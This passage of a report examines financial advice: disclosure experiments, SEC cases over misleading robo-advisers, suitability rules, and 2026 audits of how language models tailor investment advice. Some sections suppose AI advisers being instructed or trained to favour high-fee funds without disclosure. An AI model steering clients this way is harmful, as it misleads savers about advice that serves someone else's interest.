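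Sah describes a similar test on a ferry to Connecticut. A man offered passengers either $5 for completing a survey or a lottery ticket worth less than that on average. When he recommended nothing, 8% took the ticket. That rose to 20% when he recommended the ticket, and to 42% when he added that he would get a bonus if they took it. Some passengers did not want to cost him the bonus, and others did not want to imply that he was biased.

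This pressure depends on the setting. In the dice experiments, 84% of choosers followed the bad advice when the adviser told them of the conflict, compared with 52% when they learned of it from written instructions. In another version, the share fell from 88% to 50% once choosers could change their minds after the adviser had left. Both changes cost little and made a large difference, but roughly half of the choosers had also followed the bad advice in the first experiment when nobody disclosed anything. The groups and prizes differed slightly, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that having a third party disclose the conflict mostly removed the harm done by the adviser's disclosure and added little protection.

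People may also be less polite when a £100,000 pension is at stake. The researchers cite studies of other economic games in which higher stakes made little difference, but even those stakes were usually worth much less than a pension.

### Insurance agents in India

A client who distrusts her adviser needs an alternative, but people often do not look for one. In the FTC's sample, 28% of recent borrowers had contacted only one lender or broker. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, tested what happens when an adviser knows that the client has consulted another adviser. They sent trained shoppers to life insurance agents in India, where about 90% of buyers used an agent.

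Most of these shoppers needed term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period. Agents preferred to sell whole-life policies, which combine insurance with saving and earned them much higher commissions. The researchers calculated that a customer could get more than six times as much value from term insurance and a savings account as from a whole-life policy. In a pilot of 60 visits, agents gave the right recommendation 9% of the time.

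Mentioning a rival agent had no clear effect overall. But when shoppers needed term insurance and said they had heard that whole-life was good, mentioning a rival made agents about 10 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendations. Even then, the agents usually proposed it alongside a whole-life policy.

On 1 July 2010, the Indian regulator required agents to disclose their commission on unit-linked policies, a kind of whole-life insurance that invests the savings in shares. Agents already had to state the total charges, so the only new information was how much of the charges went to them. Before the change, agents recommended a unit-linked policy in 80% to 90% of visits in a typical week. Afterwards the share immediately dropped to between 40% and 65%.

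The agents switched to recommending other whole-life policies, which also paid high commissions but did not have to be sold with those commissions disclosed. They were no more likely than before to recommend term insurance, so their advice had not improved. After adjusting for differences between the visits, the researchers estimated that unit-linked recommendations fell by 19 percentage points. However, more of the later visits were to agents of the state-owned insurer, and the fall among private insurers alone could have been due to chance. In the version they published in 2017, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar also consider how much the agents' limited knowledge of the products contributed to the poor advice.

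The Indian rule and the American proposal share a weakness. The American form would have steered borrowers from brokers to direct lenders who earned the same money without disclosing it, and the Indian rule steered agents from one product to another. A rule that made AI companies disclose only commissions would encourage them to earn money some other way, such as by charging fund managers for a prominent place in answers.

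### When advisers can avoid the conflict

The Indian evidence also partly supports disclosure. Agents changed their recommendations within days, and whether the shopper asked about commission made no detectable difference. Disclosure affected the advice given even to clients who did not know how to use the information, because agents either expected to lose sales or did not want to state the figure. If the rule had covered every policy, agents could not have avoided disclosure by recommending an exempt one, though they might still have recommended the policies that paid them most.

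Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found a stronger effect when advisers could decline the conflict. Advisers knew how many dots in a grid of 900 were filled in, while clients saw only nine and had to guess how many were filled in overall. In the first experiment, advisers could not avoid the conflict, and disclosure backfired as it had with the jars. Advisers overstated the number by 92 dots on average when they had to disclose the conflict, and by 29 when they did not.

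In the second experiment, advisers chose between earning $5 if the client was accurate and $10 if the client guessed at least 100 dots too high. The conflicted deal was chosen by 63% of advisers when the choice would stay secret, but only 33% when they had to disclose it. The share of clients with an accurate guess rose from 14% to 35% with disclosure. Advisers who refused the conflict earned less on average, and most gave ethical reasons for refusing. In a third experiment, on university alumni, fewer advisers again accepted the conflict under disclosure. Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as compulsory disclosure, but in that test the client always learned if an adviser had declined to disclose.

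These results fit with the jar experiment. An adviser who cannot choose how her employer pays her can respond to a disclosure rule only by changing what she tells the client, while one who can choose may avoid the conflict and have nothing to disclose. A company that runs an AI agent has that choice, since it decides whether to take money from fund managers. A disclosure rule may therefore do more good when the company is choosing its business model than when a client reads the disclosure years later.

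Cain expects disclosure to work for experienced repeat players, such as institutional investors, who have seen enough conflicted advice to know how much to discount it. Disclosure may also help people other than the client. *Insinuation Anxiety*, a later paper by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, names oversight as another benefit. A regulator that collects disclosures from every firm can look for patterns that no single client could see, and a rival can advertise that it takes no commission. This argument is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it directly.

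Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation* suggests, based on a coin-jar experiment in which agents had reputations to protect, that competition might make compulsory disclosure unnecessary. But a reputation is only useful if clients can find out who misled them, and that is much easier when the advice is about a jar of coins than when it is about a pension.

### Biases that a model learned in training

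None of these experiments used an AI adviser, so any lesson for chatbots is partly guesswork. The pressure to comply may be weaker, since a client can ignore a chatbot in private without costing anyone a bonus or hurting their feelings. Other effects may carry over to text on a screen. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that disclosing a conflict could make readers trust a blogger's expertise more, though the effect was weaker when they stopped to think about the disclosure.

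If a company takes commissions or instructs its model to favour certain funds, it can disclose this, and the evidence on human advisers gives some idea of the effect disclosure would have. But a model could also learn to favour expensive funds from marketing material in its training data, or from raters who liked confident recommendations to buy something. This bias would not appear in any commission schedule, and the company might not know about it.

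Surgeons may be the nearest human parallel to AI advisers, because they tend to favour the treatment they trained in. Some tell patients, "I'm a surgeon, so I'm biased toward surgery". Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, studied men with early prostate cancer, for whom surgery and radiation were both reasonable options. Among patients whose surgeons mentioned the bias, 71% chose surgery, compared with 26% of the others. Surgeons who mention their bias may differ in other ways, so the experiment that followed is better evidence. Men watched videos of an actor playing the surgeon, and 74% chose surgery with the disclosure, compared with 65% without it. They took the admission of bias as a sign of expertise. A chatbot that disclosed a bias towards shares might likewise seem expert in shares.

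A general warning that the model may be biased would probably do little, like the vague warning in Cain's population test. The company could instead publish how the model behaves. Suppose it tests the model on 1,000 invented savers, and an expert panel decides that 400 of them should move their pensions. If the model tells 700 to move, at least 300 of those recommendations, or 43%, are wrong. The company can report this without knowing where the bias came from. It could also run the test with and without a disclosure in the model's instructions, to see whether the model, like the human advisers, gives worse advice after a warning.

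If the model told a saver to move her pension, she would learn from this figure that she needs a second opinion, but not whether she is one of the 300. A regulator could do more with it, by requiring the company to fix the model or stop it from advising on transfers. Both would need the figure to be true, and companies do not always describe their automated advice honestly. Schwab, for example, made misleading statements about its robo-adviser.

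## Schwab's robo-adviser and other automated advice that misled clients

A robo-adviser applies the same rules to every client, so the advice doesn't depend on which employee a client talks to. But the company can write the rules to benefit itself, or tell clients that the software does something it doesn't. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, has brought cases over both. The companies often misdescribed their services for years, and most clients had little chance of noticing.

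### From questionnaire to portfolio

A new client answers questions about her age, income, savings, goals and attitude to losses. The software turns her answers into a score and matches it to a ready-made portfolio. A score of 7 out of 10, for example, might give her 70% shares and 30% bonds. The software then buys a handful of exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares), usually cheap ones that follow an index. If shares grow to 75% of her account, the software sells some and buys bonds to restore the original mix. She does not approve these trades, so in the Mills Review's terms she is an observer.

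The rules can be fairly detailed. *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) reports that Wealthfront, a Californian robo-adviser, gives the same portfolio to everyone with the same demographic profile and attitude to risk. Its clients hold fewer shares as they get older and more if they are wealthier.

The operator can charge an open fee, such as 0.3% of the account a year. It can also fill the portfolio with its own funds and collect their charges, or keep part of the client's money as cash in its own bank, which pays her little interest and lends the money out at a higher rate. The open fee is the easiest for her to see. The cost of the cash is the returns she did not earn, so it never appears as a charge.

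### The cash in Schwab's portfolios

The brokerage Charles Schwab advertised its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, as having no advisory fee. From March 2015 to November 2018, the portfolios held between 6% and 29.4% of clients' money in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab told clients that it set these shares through a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology", but it had set them in advance to reach minimum revenue targets, according to the law firm Manatt's account of the SEC's order in *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of “No-Fee” Robo-Advisors*. Schwab's own analyses showed that the cash would reduce clients' returns under most market conditions, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022).

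Suppose a client has a $50,000 portfolio with 10% in cash. The $5,000 in cash earns 0.5%, or $25 a year. If it were invested like the rest of the portfolio, it could be expected to earn 6%, or $300. She therefore gives up an expected $275 a year, while an open fee of 0.3% on the whole portfolio would cost her $150. At the same rates, holding 6% in cash would cost her $165 a year, and holding 29.4% would cost about $809.

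The company may gain less than she loses. If its bank lends out her $5,000 at 3% and pays her 0.5%, it makes $125 before its own costs. She and the company would then both be better off with the open fee of $150, but the company could no longer advertise that it charges no advisory fee.

These figures assume that the cash replaces investments earning 6%. If a cautious client would otherwise have held safe bonds earning 2%, she gives up only $75. In a year when the other investments lose 10%, the cash leaves her $525 better off. So holding cash can make sense for some clients, and a client who saw it on her statement could reasonably assume that Schwab had put it there to protect her.

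She would not have learned much by waiting for results either. Suppose she knew enough to compare her account each year with the same investments without the cash, and the investments' returns had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. She would need about 30 years to detect the loss by the test applied earlier to the pension saver.

Schwab had disclosed part of the conflict. Its brochures told clients that its bank earned income from the cash, as Manatt notes, but gave a false reason for the amount of cash. A careful reader would have known that Schwab had something to gain, but would still have concluded that the amount was an investment judgement. The disclosure experiments suggest that many clients would have struggled to use even a truthful explanation.

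In June 2022, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients, made up of $52 million in repaid gains and a $135 million penalty. In its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* (2022), Charles Schwab neither admits nor denies the allegations and says it had dealt with these matters years earlier.

### Ally's 30% in cash

Ally Invest, a smaller American firm, began offering a similar account in September 2019. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026), the account had no advisory fee, kept 30% of the client's money in cash and was partly intended to attract novice investors. An outside broker held the cash, deposited it at banks, including Ally's own, and passed part of the interest to Ally's brokerage arm. For the first three years, Ally recommended this account by default to new robo-advice clients.

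Ally told clients that it kept 30% of their portfolios in cash and advertised the cash as a buffer against risk, according to American Banker's *Ally to pay $500,000 after SEC finds robo-advisor infractions*. Until August 2025, it did not disclose that it had chosen 30% partly to make up for the fee it did not charge. It also claimed to manage portfolios by Modern Portfolio Theory, a standard method of balancing risk against return, but applied the theory only to the other 70%.

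Ally went more than three years after the Schwab settlement without explaining the cash. It stopped recommending the account by default in September 2022 and corrected the claim about Modern Portfolio Theory the next month. The Schwab case may have prompted these two changes.

The SEC fined Ally $500,000, payable to the US Treasury, and ordered it to send affected clients a copy of the order. The SEC did not order Ally to repay them or to hold less cash, and Manatt points out that it made no finding of harm to investors. Ally's violation was failing to tell clients enough, so a company that fully explains its reasons for holding cash can satisfy this part of the law and keep the same portfolio. That explanation helps only clients who can work out what the cash costs them.

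A conflict of interest can also arise after the software has run. In September 2026 the SEC fined Zoe Financial, a service that matches clients with advisers, $450,000 over an undisclosed referral conflict. Its salespeople often went beyond the matching algorithm to recommend advisers on the company's own investment platform (Almazora, 2026, *SEC fines Zoe Financial $450K over undisclosed referral conflict*), so a reviewer who tested only the algorithm would have missed the conflict.

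### Tax software that did not work as described

Wealthfront and its rival Betterment got into trouble over tax-loss harvesting, a service that sells investments at a loss to reduce the client's tax bill. Suppose a client bought a fund for $10,000 that is now worth $8,000. The software sells it and buys a very similar fund, so her investments hardly change. She can set the $2,000 loss against gains elsewhere, and at a tax rate of 15% she saves $300 this year, though she may owe more later because the new fund cost her less. If she buys the original fund again within 30 days, the sale becomes a wash sale under US tax law, and she cannot use the loss this year.

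Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts to avoid wash sales. The SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018) found that it did not, and that its software could cause a wash sale when it rebalanced a portfolio or carried out a client's own instructions. At least 31% of the accounts in the tax-loss harvesting program had one. Wash sales made up only about 2.3% of the losses harvested between 2014 and 2016, so for every $2,000 harvested, the average client had to put off claiming about $46, worth $7 in tax at a rate of 15%.

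The SEC also found that Wealthfront had paid bloggers about $97,000 for bringing in clients but had not made the required disclosures. The company had also republished praise on Twitter from its employees and investors without mentioning their interest in the company. The SEC fined Wealthfront $250,000 in what was one of the agency's first two cases against robo-advisers.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) describes four problems with Betterment's automated tax-loss harvesting. Betterment began checking accounts for losses every other trading day instead of daily, because of limits on how much it could trade. It did not analyse how this would affect clients, and kept telling them that the service ran every day. It also restricted harvesting for clients who combined its own portfolio with another manager's, to avoid tax problems when both held the same funds, but did not tell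 them. Finally, two coding errors switched harvesting off for some clients who had asked for it.

| Problem | How long it lasted | Effect on clients | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwab gave a false reason for the cash | March 2015 to November 2018 | Lower returns under most market conditions | SEC investigation; Schwab's own analyses already showed the cost |
| Ally did not explain the cash | September 2019 to August 2025 | No finding of harm | Not stated in the order; Ally had set the share itself |
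| Wealthfront did not monitor for wash sales | October 2012 to May 2016 | Wash sales in at least 31% of accounts | Not stated in the order |
| Betterment checked accounts every other day | January 2016 to April 2019 | About 25,000 clients lost $1.9 million in tax benefits | Betterment had made the change itself |
| Betterment restricted harvesting across two portfolios | September 2017 to January 2019 | At least 3,200 accounts lost about $1 million | Betterment had designed the limits itself |
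| A database error switched off harvesting | April 2016 to January 2019 | At least 150 accounts affected | An outside adviser asked Betterment about it |
| An error switched off harvesting in joint trust accounts | November 2015 to June 2018 | More than 600 accounts affected | A client asked Betterment about it |

The two coding errors together cost at least 700 accounts about $1.1 million, or almost $1,600 each. The change in how often Betterment checked for losses cost the average affected client only about $76. Shortfalls that small are hard for anyone outside the company to find.

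A client's statement doesn't list trades the software should have made but didn't. Betterment emailed clients whenever it harvested a loss, but a client who got no emails couldn't tell from that whether the service was switched off or her investments had gone up.

A single client's question exposed an error in more than 600 accounts because the software treated every joint trust account the same way. A chatbot may give two people different answers to the same question, so one person's complaint would reveal less about the advice others received.

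Betterment responded poorly to the errors it learned about. After the client's question in June 2018, it fixed the error but told no other affected clients, because it wrongly concluded that they had lost nothing. The outside adviser's question in January 2019 exposed an error that had lasted nearly three years, but Betterment mentioned only 2018 in its emails to clients. It paid some of them about $28,600 in total, all for that year. It also credited about $9,000 to the adviser's own clients after the adviser asked how much harvesting they were getting, but did not compensate others affected by the same restrictions.

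In July 2018, Betterment added a line to its contract saying it did not guarantee how often it would harvest tax losses. It did not notify existing clients, because the contract left them to check the website periodically for changes. When SEC staff asked which clients had turned on tax-loss harvesting, Betterment had no accurate records for March 2016 to October 2017, which made it hard for the SEC to check what had happened.

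Betterment paid a $9 million penalty to be distributed to affected clients, more than twice the roughly $4 million in tax benefits they had lost. Like Wealthfront and Ally, it settled without admitting or denying the findings. The order came four years after the last of the tax problems ended. That is slow, but a client would take much longer to detect a small loss by looking at her returns.

### The SEC's 2021 examinations

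In November 2021 the SEC published findings from examinations across the industry. Stradley's *SEC Spotlight on Robo-Advisers* (2021) reports that nearly all the firms examined had received deficiency letters. A deficiency letter lists problems for a firm to fix and does not mean that clients lost money. But some of the problems resembled those at Betterment, including a failure to check that algorithms worked as intended.

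The examiners also singled out the questionnaires that firms used to judge clients' attitude to risk, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC warns of widespread issues with robo-advice* (2021). A flawed questionnaire affects which portfolio a client is given, however well the software then manages it. The National Law Review reports that some firms had also failed to tell clients in writing about changes to their accounts, or had improperly restricted withdrawals.

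The SEC suggested, among other things, that firms test their advisory software periodically. This need not be difficult for tax-loss harvesting. A firm could create a dummy account of every type, including a joint trust, put a losing investment in each, and see which ones the software sold. That would probably have revealed Betterment's joint trust error within days instead of two and a half years. Testing would not have helped at Schwab, because the software held as much cash as the company wanted it to.

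Betterment's case also shows that a written policy is not enough. In July 2017 it began requiring its compliance staff to consider whether software changes needed new disclosures, but its false statements about daily checks continued until 2019. The SEC blamed this partly on poor communication between the engineers who changed the algorithms and the compliance staff who reviewed what clients read.

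### Clients who did better with a robo-adviser

Without robo-advisers, many savers would choose investments by themselves, and there is good evidence that automated advice can improve on their choices. These cases are therefore not a reason for people to avoid robo-advisers.

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018; journal version 2019) studied a tool that an Indian brokerage offered its clients for free. The software calculated a better-balanced portfolio from the client's existing shares and up to 15 others that the brokerage had selected. The client could then make all the trades with one click, which removed much of the effort that may have discouraged clients in the German trial of free advice.

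Investors who had held fewer than five stocks became better diversified, and their portfolios fluctuated less and performed better. Those who already held more than ten saw little change in diversification and no improvement in average returns, but they traded more and paid the brokerage more in fees. In both groups the tool reduced common mistakes, such as buying stocks because they had recently risen, and selling shares that had gained value while keeping those that had lost it.

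People who choose to use such a tool may already be changing how they invest. To account for this, D'Acunto and colleagues looked at days when the brokerage's staff phoned clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who did not pick up, and the results held. The comparison is imperfect because people who answer and agree to try something new may differ from those who do not answer.

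Reher and Sokolinski studied who gains when a robo-adviser accepts smaller investments. In 2015 Wealthfront cut its minimum investment from $5,000 to $500. The share of its clients from the second- and third-poorest fifths of American households, with roughly $1,000 to $42,000 in wealth, then more than doubled, rising by 16 percentage points. Before the change, most new clients from these groups had invested exactly the minimum, which suggests that many wanted to invest less. The share from the poorest fifth did not increase.

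The researchers estimated that the new clients gained the equivalent of 0.8% more lifetime consumption. Those over 55 gained 1.7% and those under 35 gained 0.6%, partly because many younger people would have saved enough to reach the old minimum anyway. The robo-adviser's portfolios were much better diversified than those investors built themselves, and their expected return was about 2 percentage points a year higher. The consumption gains come from an economic model, not from tracking clients over decades, and part of the higher expected return is a reward for taking other kinds of risk.

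When Wealthfront made this change, it was still falsely telling clients that it monitored their accounts for wash sales. If the model is right, the company was leaving many of those clients better off even as it misled them. The hidden cash in the $50,000 example costs 0.55 points a year, well below the 2 points that the average self-directed investor might gain. With 29.4% in cash, however, the cost rises to about 1.6 points, which is most of the gain. The comparison is rough because it combines two companies' portfolios, but it shows that a misleading service can leave clients better off than no service would, even when hidden costs cancel most of the benefit.

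Clients may not be able to tell how much they are giving up. In comments on an earlier draft of the Wealthfront study, Reuter (2022) called it an open question whether middle-class households could work out how much robo-advice is worth to them. Some may overrate the portfolios they manage themselves and turn down a service that would leave them better off even after its hidden costs.

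## Suitability rules and whether language models meet them

A client who cannot tell whether advice is good probably cannot tell whether it suits her either. Suitability rules make the adviser responsible for checking that it does. Before recommending an investment, the adviser must collect facts about the client, such as her age, debts and attitude to losses, and have good reason to think the investment fits them. A regulator or ombudsman can examine the adviser's reasons later, so the client doesn't have to judge the advice herself.

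Suitability rules protect a client only if advisers use the facts they collect, and many human advisers seem to make little use of them. Language models respond to what clients tell them, but two audits published in 2026 found that their advice depends heavily on the client's answer to a single question, which people often answer differently when asked again.

### What advisers must find out and justify

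The older standard for American brokers is *2111. Suitability*, a rule of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. The broker must understand a product well enough to believe that it could suit some investors, and must have reasonable grounds to believe that it suits this customer. A series of trades must also not be excessive, even if each trade looks suitable alone. This limit matters for AI agents, which can trade far more often than people.

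The broker must try to find out the customer's age, finances, tax status, other investments, goals, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. The broker can leave one of these out only with a documented reason why it does not matter for that customer. A disclaimer does not remove these duties. But a broker does not have to tailor advice to an institution that can evaluate the risks independently and confirms that it is using its own judgement.

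Since June 2020, the SEC's *Regulation best interest* has instead governed brokers' recommendations to people who invest for themselves or their families. It keeps the same duties but raises the standard from suitability to the customer's best interest. The broker must weigh costs and must not put its own interest first. If two funds hold the same shares but one charges 0.2% a year and the other 1.5%, a broker could more easily defend the expensive fund as suitable than as in the customer's best interest. Firms must also disclose their conflicts of interest and end short-term sales contests, quotas and bonuses for particular securities.

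Investment advisers, including robo-advisers such as Wealthfront, are a separate legal category and owe their clients a fiduciary duty. The SEC's *Staff Bulletin* on the two standards traces both to the same principles.

The European Union's MiFID II rules give more detail on how firms should collect the facts. The detailed provisions on the *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness* require firms to take reasonable steps to make sure the information is reliable. *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* (2023), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, explains what this means in practice. A firm should ask a client how large a loss she would accept over a given period, not simply whether she feels comfortable taking risks. If her answers conflict, for example because she is cautious but has ambitious goals, the firm should contact her to resolve the conflict.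 A robo-adviser can flag such answers automatically.

ESMA also tells firms not to suggest that the client decides what is suitable. It wants them to watch for client profiles that change shortly before a recommendation, because an adviser may have persuaded the client to give answers that fit a particular product.

British rules remain close to the EU's. Under the FCA's *COBS 9A Suitability* chapter, a firm that cannot get the facts it needs must not make a recommendation. It may rely on what the client says unless it knows, or ought to know, that an answer is plainly out of date, wrong or incomplete. An ordinary client must receive a written report on how the advice fits her goals, her attitude to risk and her capacity for loss. A firm that advises her to sell one investment and buy another must be able to show that the benefits exceed the costs. A firm that automates its advice is still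 responsible for meeting these requirements. The rules apply to regulated firms, so they do not automatically cover a general-purpose chatbot.

All four sets of rules cover both a client's willingness to take risk and her ability to bear losses. A 60-year-old who enjoys risk but must repay a mortgage in two years cannot afford a large loss. An adviser who puts her money in shares because she asked for risk has considered only her willingness.

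Britain's regulator will soon let firms collect less information. The FCA's *PS26/27* (2026), published on 2 December 2026, makes it easier for firms to advise on one need without reviewing the client's entire finances. The new rules start on 2 June 2027, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA launches limited scope advice framework* (2026). The FCA's earlier consultation, *CP26/10*, proposed that advisers consider "sufficient" information instead of "necessary" information.

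The FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice* adds that firms do not need detailed questionnaires to assess a client's attitude to risk. This should make advice cheaper, which could help the many savers who go without it. But each remaining answer will matter more, and a single question is a poor measure of a client's attitude to risk.

These rules require the adviser to have good reasons for a recommendation, but they don't define the right portfolio. How well they protect clients therefore depends on how well someone checks those reasons. Suitability rules applied to the advice on British Steel pension transfers, yet nearly half of that advice was unsuitable.

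### How closely human advisers follow their clients' circumstances

*Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) measured how much Canadian clients' portfolios depended on the facts their advisers had collected. Three of the researchers also worked on the study, described earlier, of Canadian advisers' own investments. The main data came from three firms and covered 581,044 clients and 5,920 advisers between 1999 and 2012. Advisers had used a standard form to record each client's risk tolerance, time horizon, income, wealth and financial knowledge at the start of the relationship.

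These facts had some effect. Clients with the lowest stated risk tolerance held about 40% of their money in shares, and those with the highest held about 80%. But 33 client characteristics together explained only 13.1% of the variation in how much clients held in shares. Adding the adviser's identity raised the figure to 31.6%.

When advisers are ranked by how much they favour shares, an adviser at the 75th percentile would put 20 percentage points more of a similar client's money into shares than one at the 25th. On the median account of C$27,330, that is about C$5,500. A client's stated risk tolerance would have to rise three levels, from "low to moderate" to "high", to have the same effect.

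Foerster and colleagues tested whether clients were simply choosing advisers who shared their tastes. They studied clients who had changed advisers, which let them account for each client's lasting habits. Those habits explained 30% of the variation, and adding the adviser's identity raised this to 45%. Where the researchers could see an adviser's own portfolio, it predicted the clients' portfolios better than anything else they measured.

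Several portfolios can suit the same client, so the 13.1% figure does not mean that the other portfolios were unsuitable. The advisers also did some good by getting people to invest. The researchers estimated that having an adviser raised the proportion of a household's money in shares by 30 percentage points. If shares return 6 points a year more than safe investments, that adds 1.8 points to the expected annual return on the whole portfolio. But clients paid about 1.7 points a year more than they would have paid for a life-cycle fund, which moves from shares to bonds as the investor ages. The extra fees therefore took nearly all of the gain, and clients received advice with little tailoring.

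Language models might do better than human advisers because they can read a client's whole profile every time and have no portfolio of their own to copy.

### Which facts affect a model's advice

*One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) tested how much of a client's profile affects a model's recommendations. Lo is the finance professor who warned that brokerages could instruct models to favour products that pay commission.

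The researchers invented 1,000 clients who differed in age, income, savings, debt, dependants, risk tolerance, investment experience, time horizon, education and marital status. Older people tend to have more savings, which makes it hard to tell which of the two changed the advice, so the researchers chose combinations in which such traits were almost unrelated. Four OpenAI models then divided each client's money among 20 products, from savings accounts to cryptocurrency, and explained their choices.

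Ross and Lo next fitted a simpler statistical model to each language model's advice. For each type of investment, the simpler model learned to predict the recommended percentage from the client's traits. If its predictions are accurate, it gives a fair picture of what the advice depends on. It also gives each trait an importance share, and the shares add up to 1. Squaring the shares and adding them up gives a measure called feature concentration, or FC:

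FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

Here k is the number of traits and each s is one trait's share. With five equally important traits, every share is 0.2, and FC is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If one trait has a share of 0.8 and the other four have 0.05 each, FC is 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65. An FC of 1 would mean that only one trait mattered.

GPT-4o, the oldest of the four models, relied most heavily on a single answer. Its FC for shares was 0.78, almost entirely because stated risk tolerance accounted for 88.2% of the importance. The simpler model explained 88% of the variation in GPT-4o's advice on shares, so these figures are fairly reliable. The newer models relied on a wider range of answers, but risk tolerance still accounted for more than half of the importance for shares.

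| Importance of stated risk tolerance | Shares, no web search | Shares, with web search | Bonds, no web search | Bonds, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% | 38.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% | 51.9% | 43.1% |

Ross and Lo also tested the models with web search, which they had to make compulsory because the models almost never searched when they had the choice. Search reduced GPT-4o's reliance on risk tolerance from 82.4% to 42.1% for cash, but hardly at all for bonds, and it increased GPT-5.4 Mini's reliance. The paper also reports that search raised GPT-4o's FC for stocks by 16%, which looks like a misprint for a fall of 16%. An increase would take FC to about 0.9, and FC cannot exceed 0.7 when the largest share is 0.81.

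Search made all four models' portfolios more diversified but the GPT-5.4 models' advice less tailored to each client. Ross and Lo scored the overlap between every pair of clients' portfolios from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). With search, GPT-5.4's average score rose from 0.36 to 0.43. Ross and Lo suggest that searching drew the models towards the same current products.

Some economists would defend the emphasis on risk tolerance, but the law requires regulated advisers to consider the client's finances and time horizon regardless. In the simplest theories of investment, as Foerster and colleagues note, differences in risk aversion fully explain why people should hold different amounts in shares. Ross and Lo cite a study of 32 language models that found a similar pattern and treated it as broadly appropriate. In response, they argue that people misreport their risk tolerance, overstating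 it when markets are rising and understating it after losses, and that suitability depends on what a client can afford to lose.

A high FC can be appropriate, though. For tax-advantaged accounts, the most important fact was whether the client was saving for education, which accounted for 83.8% of the importance for GPT-4o. These accounts included a college savings plan, so an adviser should rely heavily on that fact.

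The audit also casts doubt on written explanations as evidence of suitability. British firms must explain to clients how advice fits them, and a language model can write a persuasive explanation in seconds. When GPT-5.4 used search, its portfolios became more alike, yet two other language models generally preferred the explanations it wrote with search. A reviewer who read the explanations one at a time would probably miss the similarity. To find it, the reviewer would have to change the facts about the client and see whether the advice changed.

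Ross and Lo invented their clients and chose each trait almost independently of the others, which produced some unlikely people, such as pensioners with very long time horizons. Ross and Lo want to repeat the test on realistic profiles. All four models also came from one company, which has since released newer ones.

### Asking the same person twice

Relying on one answer is a bigger problem because people's answers often change. The US Survey of Consumer Finances asked the same households in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers ranging from none to substantial. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that in 41% of the 3,712 households where the same person answered both times, that person chose a different answer the second time.

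The financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people had probably changed their minds, although the average answer barely changed. In a separate study in Basel and Berlin, with no crisis in between, 36% of 171 people gave answers that differed by at least two points on a scale of 0 to 10 within six months.

Bakshi and colleagues then built profiles of 800 of the American households, listing each household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007. They gave each profile to seven models from five companies, once with the 2007 answer about risk and once with the 2009 answer, and changed nothing else. Each time, the models recommended a percentage to hold in shares. The researchers also sent identical prompts twice for 200 of the households to measure how much the advice varied by chance.

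| Average change in recommended shares, in percentage points | All households | Households whose answer changed | Identical prompt sent twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

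When a household's answer changed, the recommended allocation to shares changed by 24 to 35 percentage points on average. The saver with a £100,000 pension would move £24,000 to £35,000 into or out of shares because she ticked a different box. Chance explains little of this, since repeating an identical prompt changed the recommendation by only 0.6 to 4.2 points.

Telling the models that they were fiduciaries who must act in the client's best interest did not solve the problem. In a test on 100 households, the advice changed about as much with this wording as without it.

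The changes were largest for households under 40, at 20.4 points, compared with 10.0 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and when they did, the models moved their advice further. Poorer households saw larger changes too, but most of that difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for age, income and education.

In another test, Bakshi and colleagues gave each of 100 households every possible answer to the risk question, from 0 (no risk at all) to 10. At 10, the seven newer models took age into account, recommending an average of 85% in shares for clients under 40 and 55% for those aged 60 and over. But at 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no shares for any household, whatever the client's age or wealth.

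The researchers acknowledge that a human adviser who relied as heavily on one answer would give equally changeable advice. But they cite a comparison in which a language model's advice was about three times as sensitive to stated risk tolerance as human advice. The Canadian evidence is consistent with this, since the advisers' own habits affected portfolios more than their clients' answers did. Those advisers may have given steadier advice partly because they paid less attention to the client.

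### How much an unreliable answer should count

Some change in the advice is right, because a client's attitude to risk should affect her portfolio. Bakshi and colleagues estimated how much change is right using a standard method from psychological testing, which treats each answer as a mixture of the person's real attitude and random noise.

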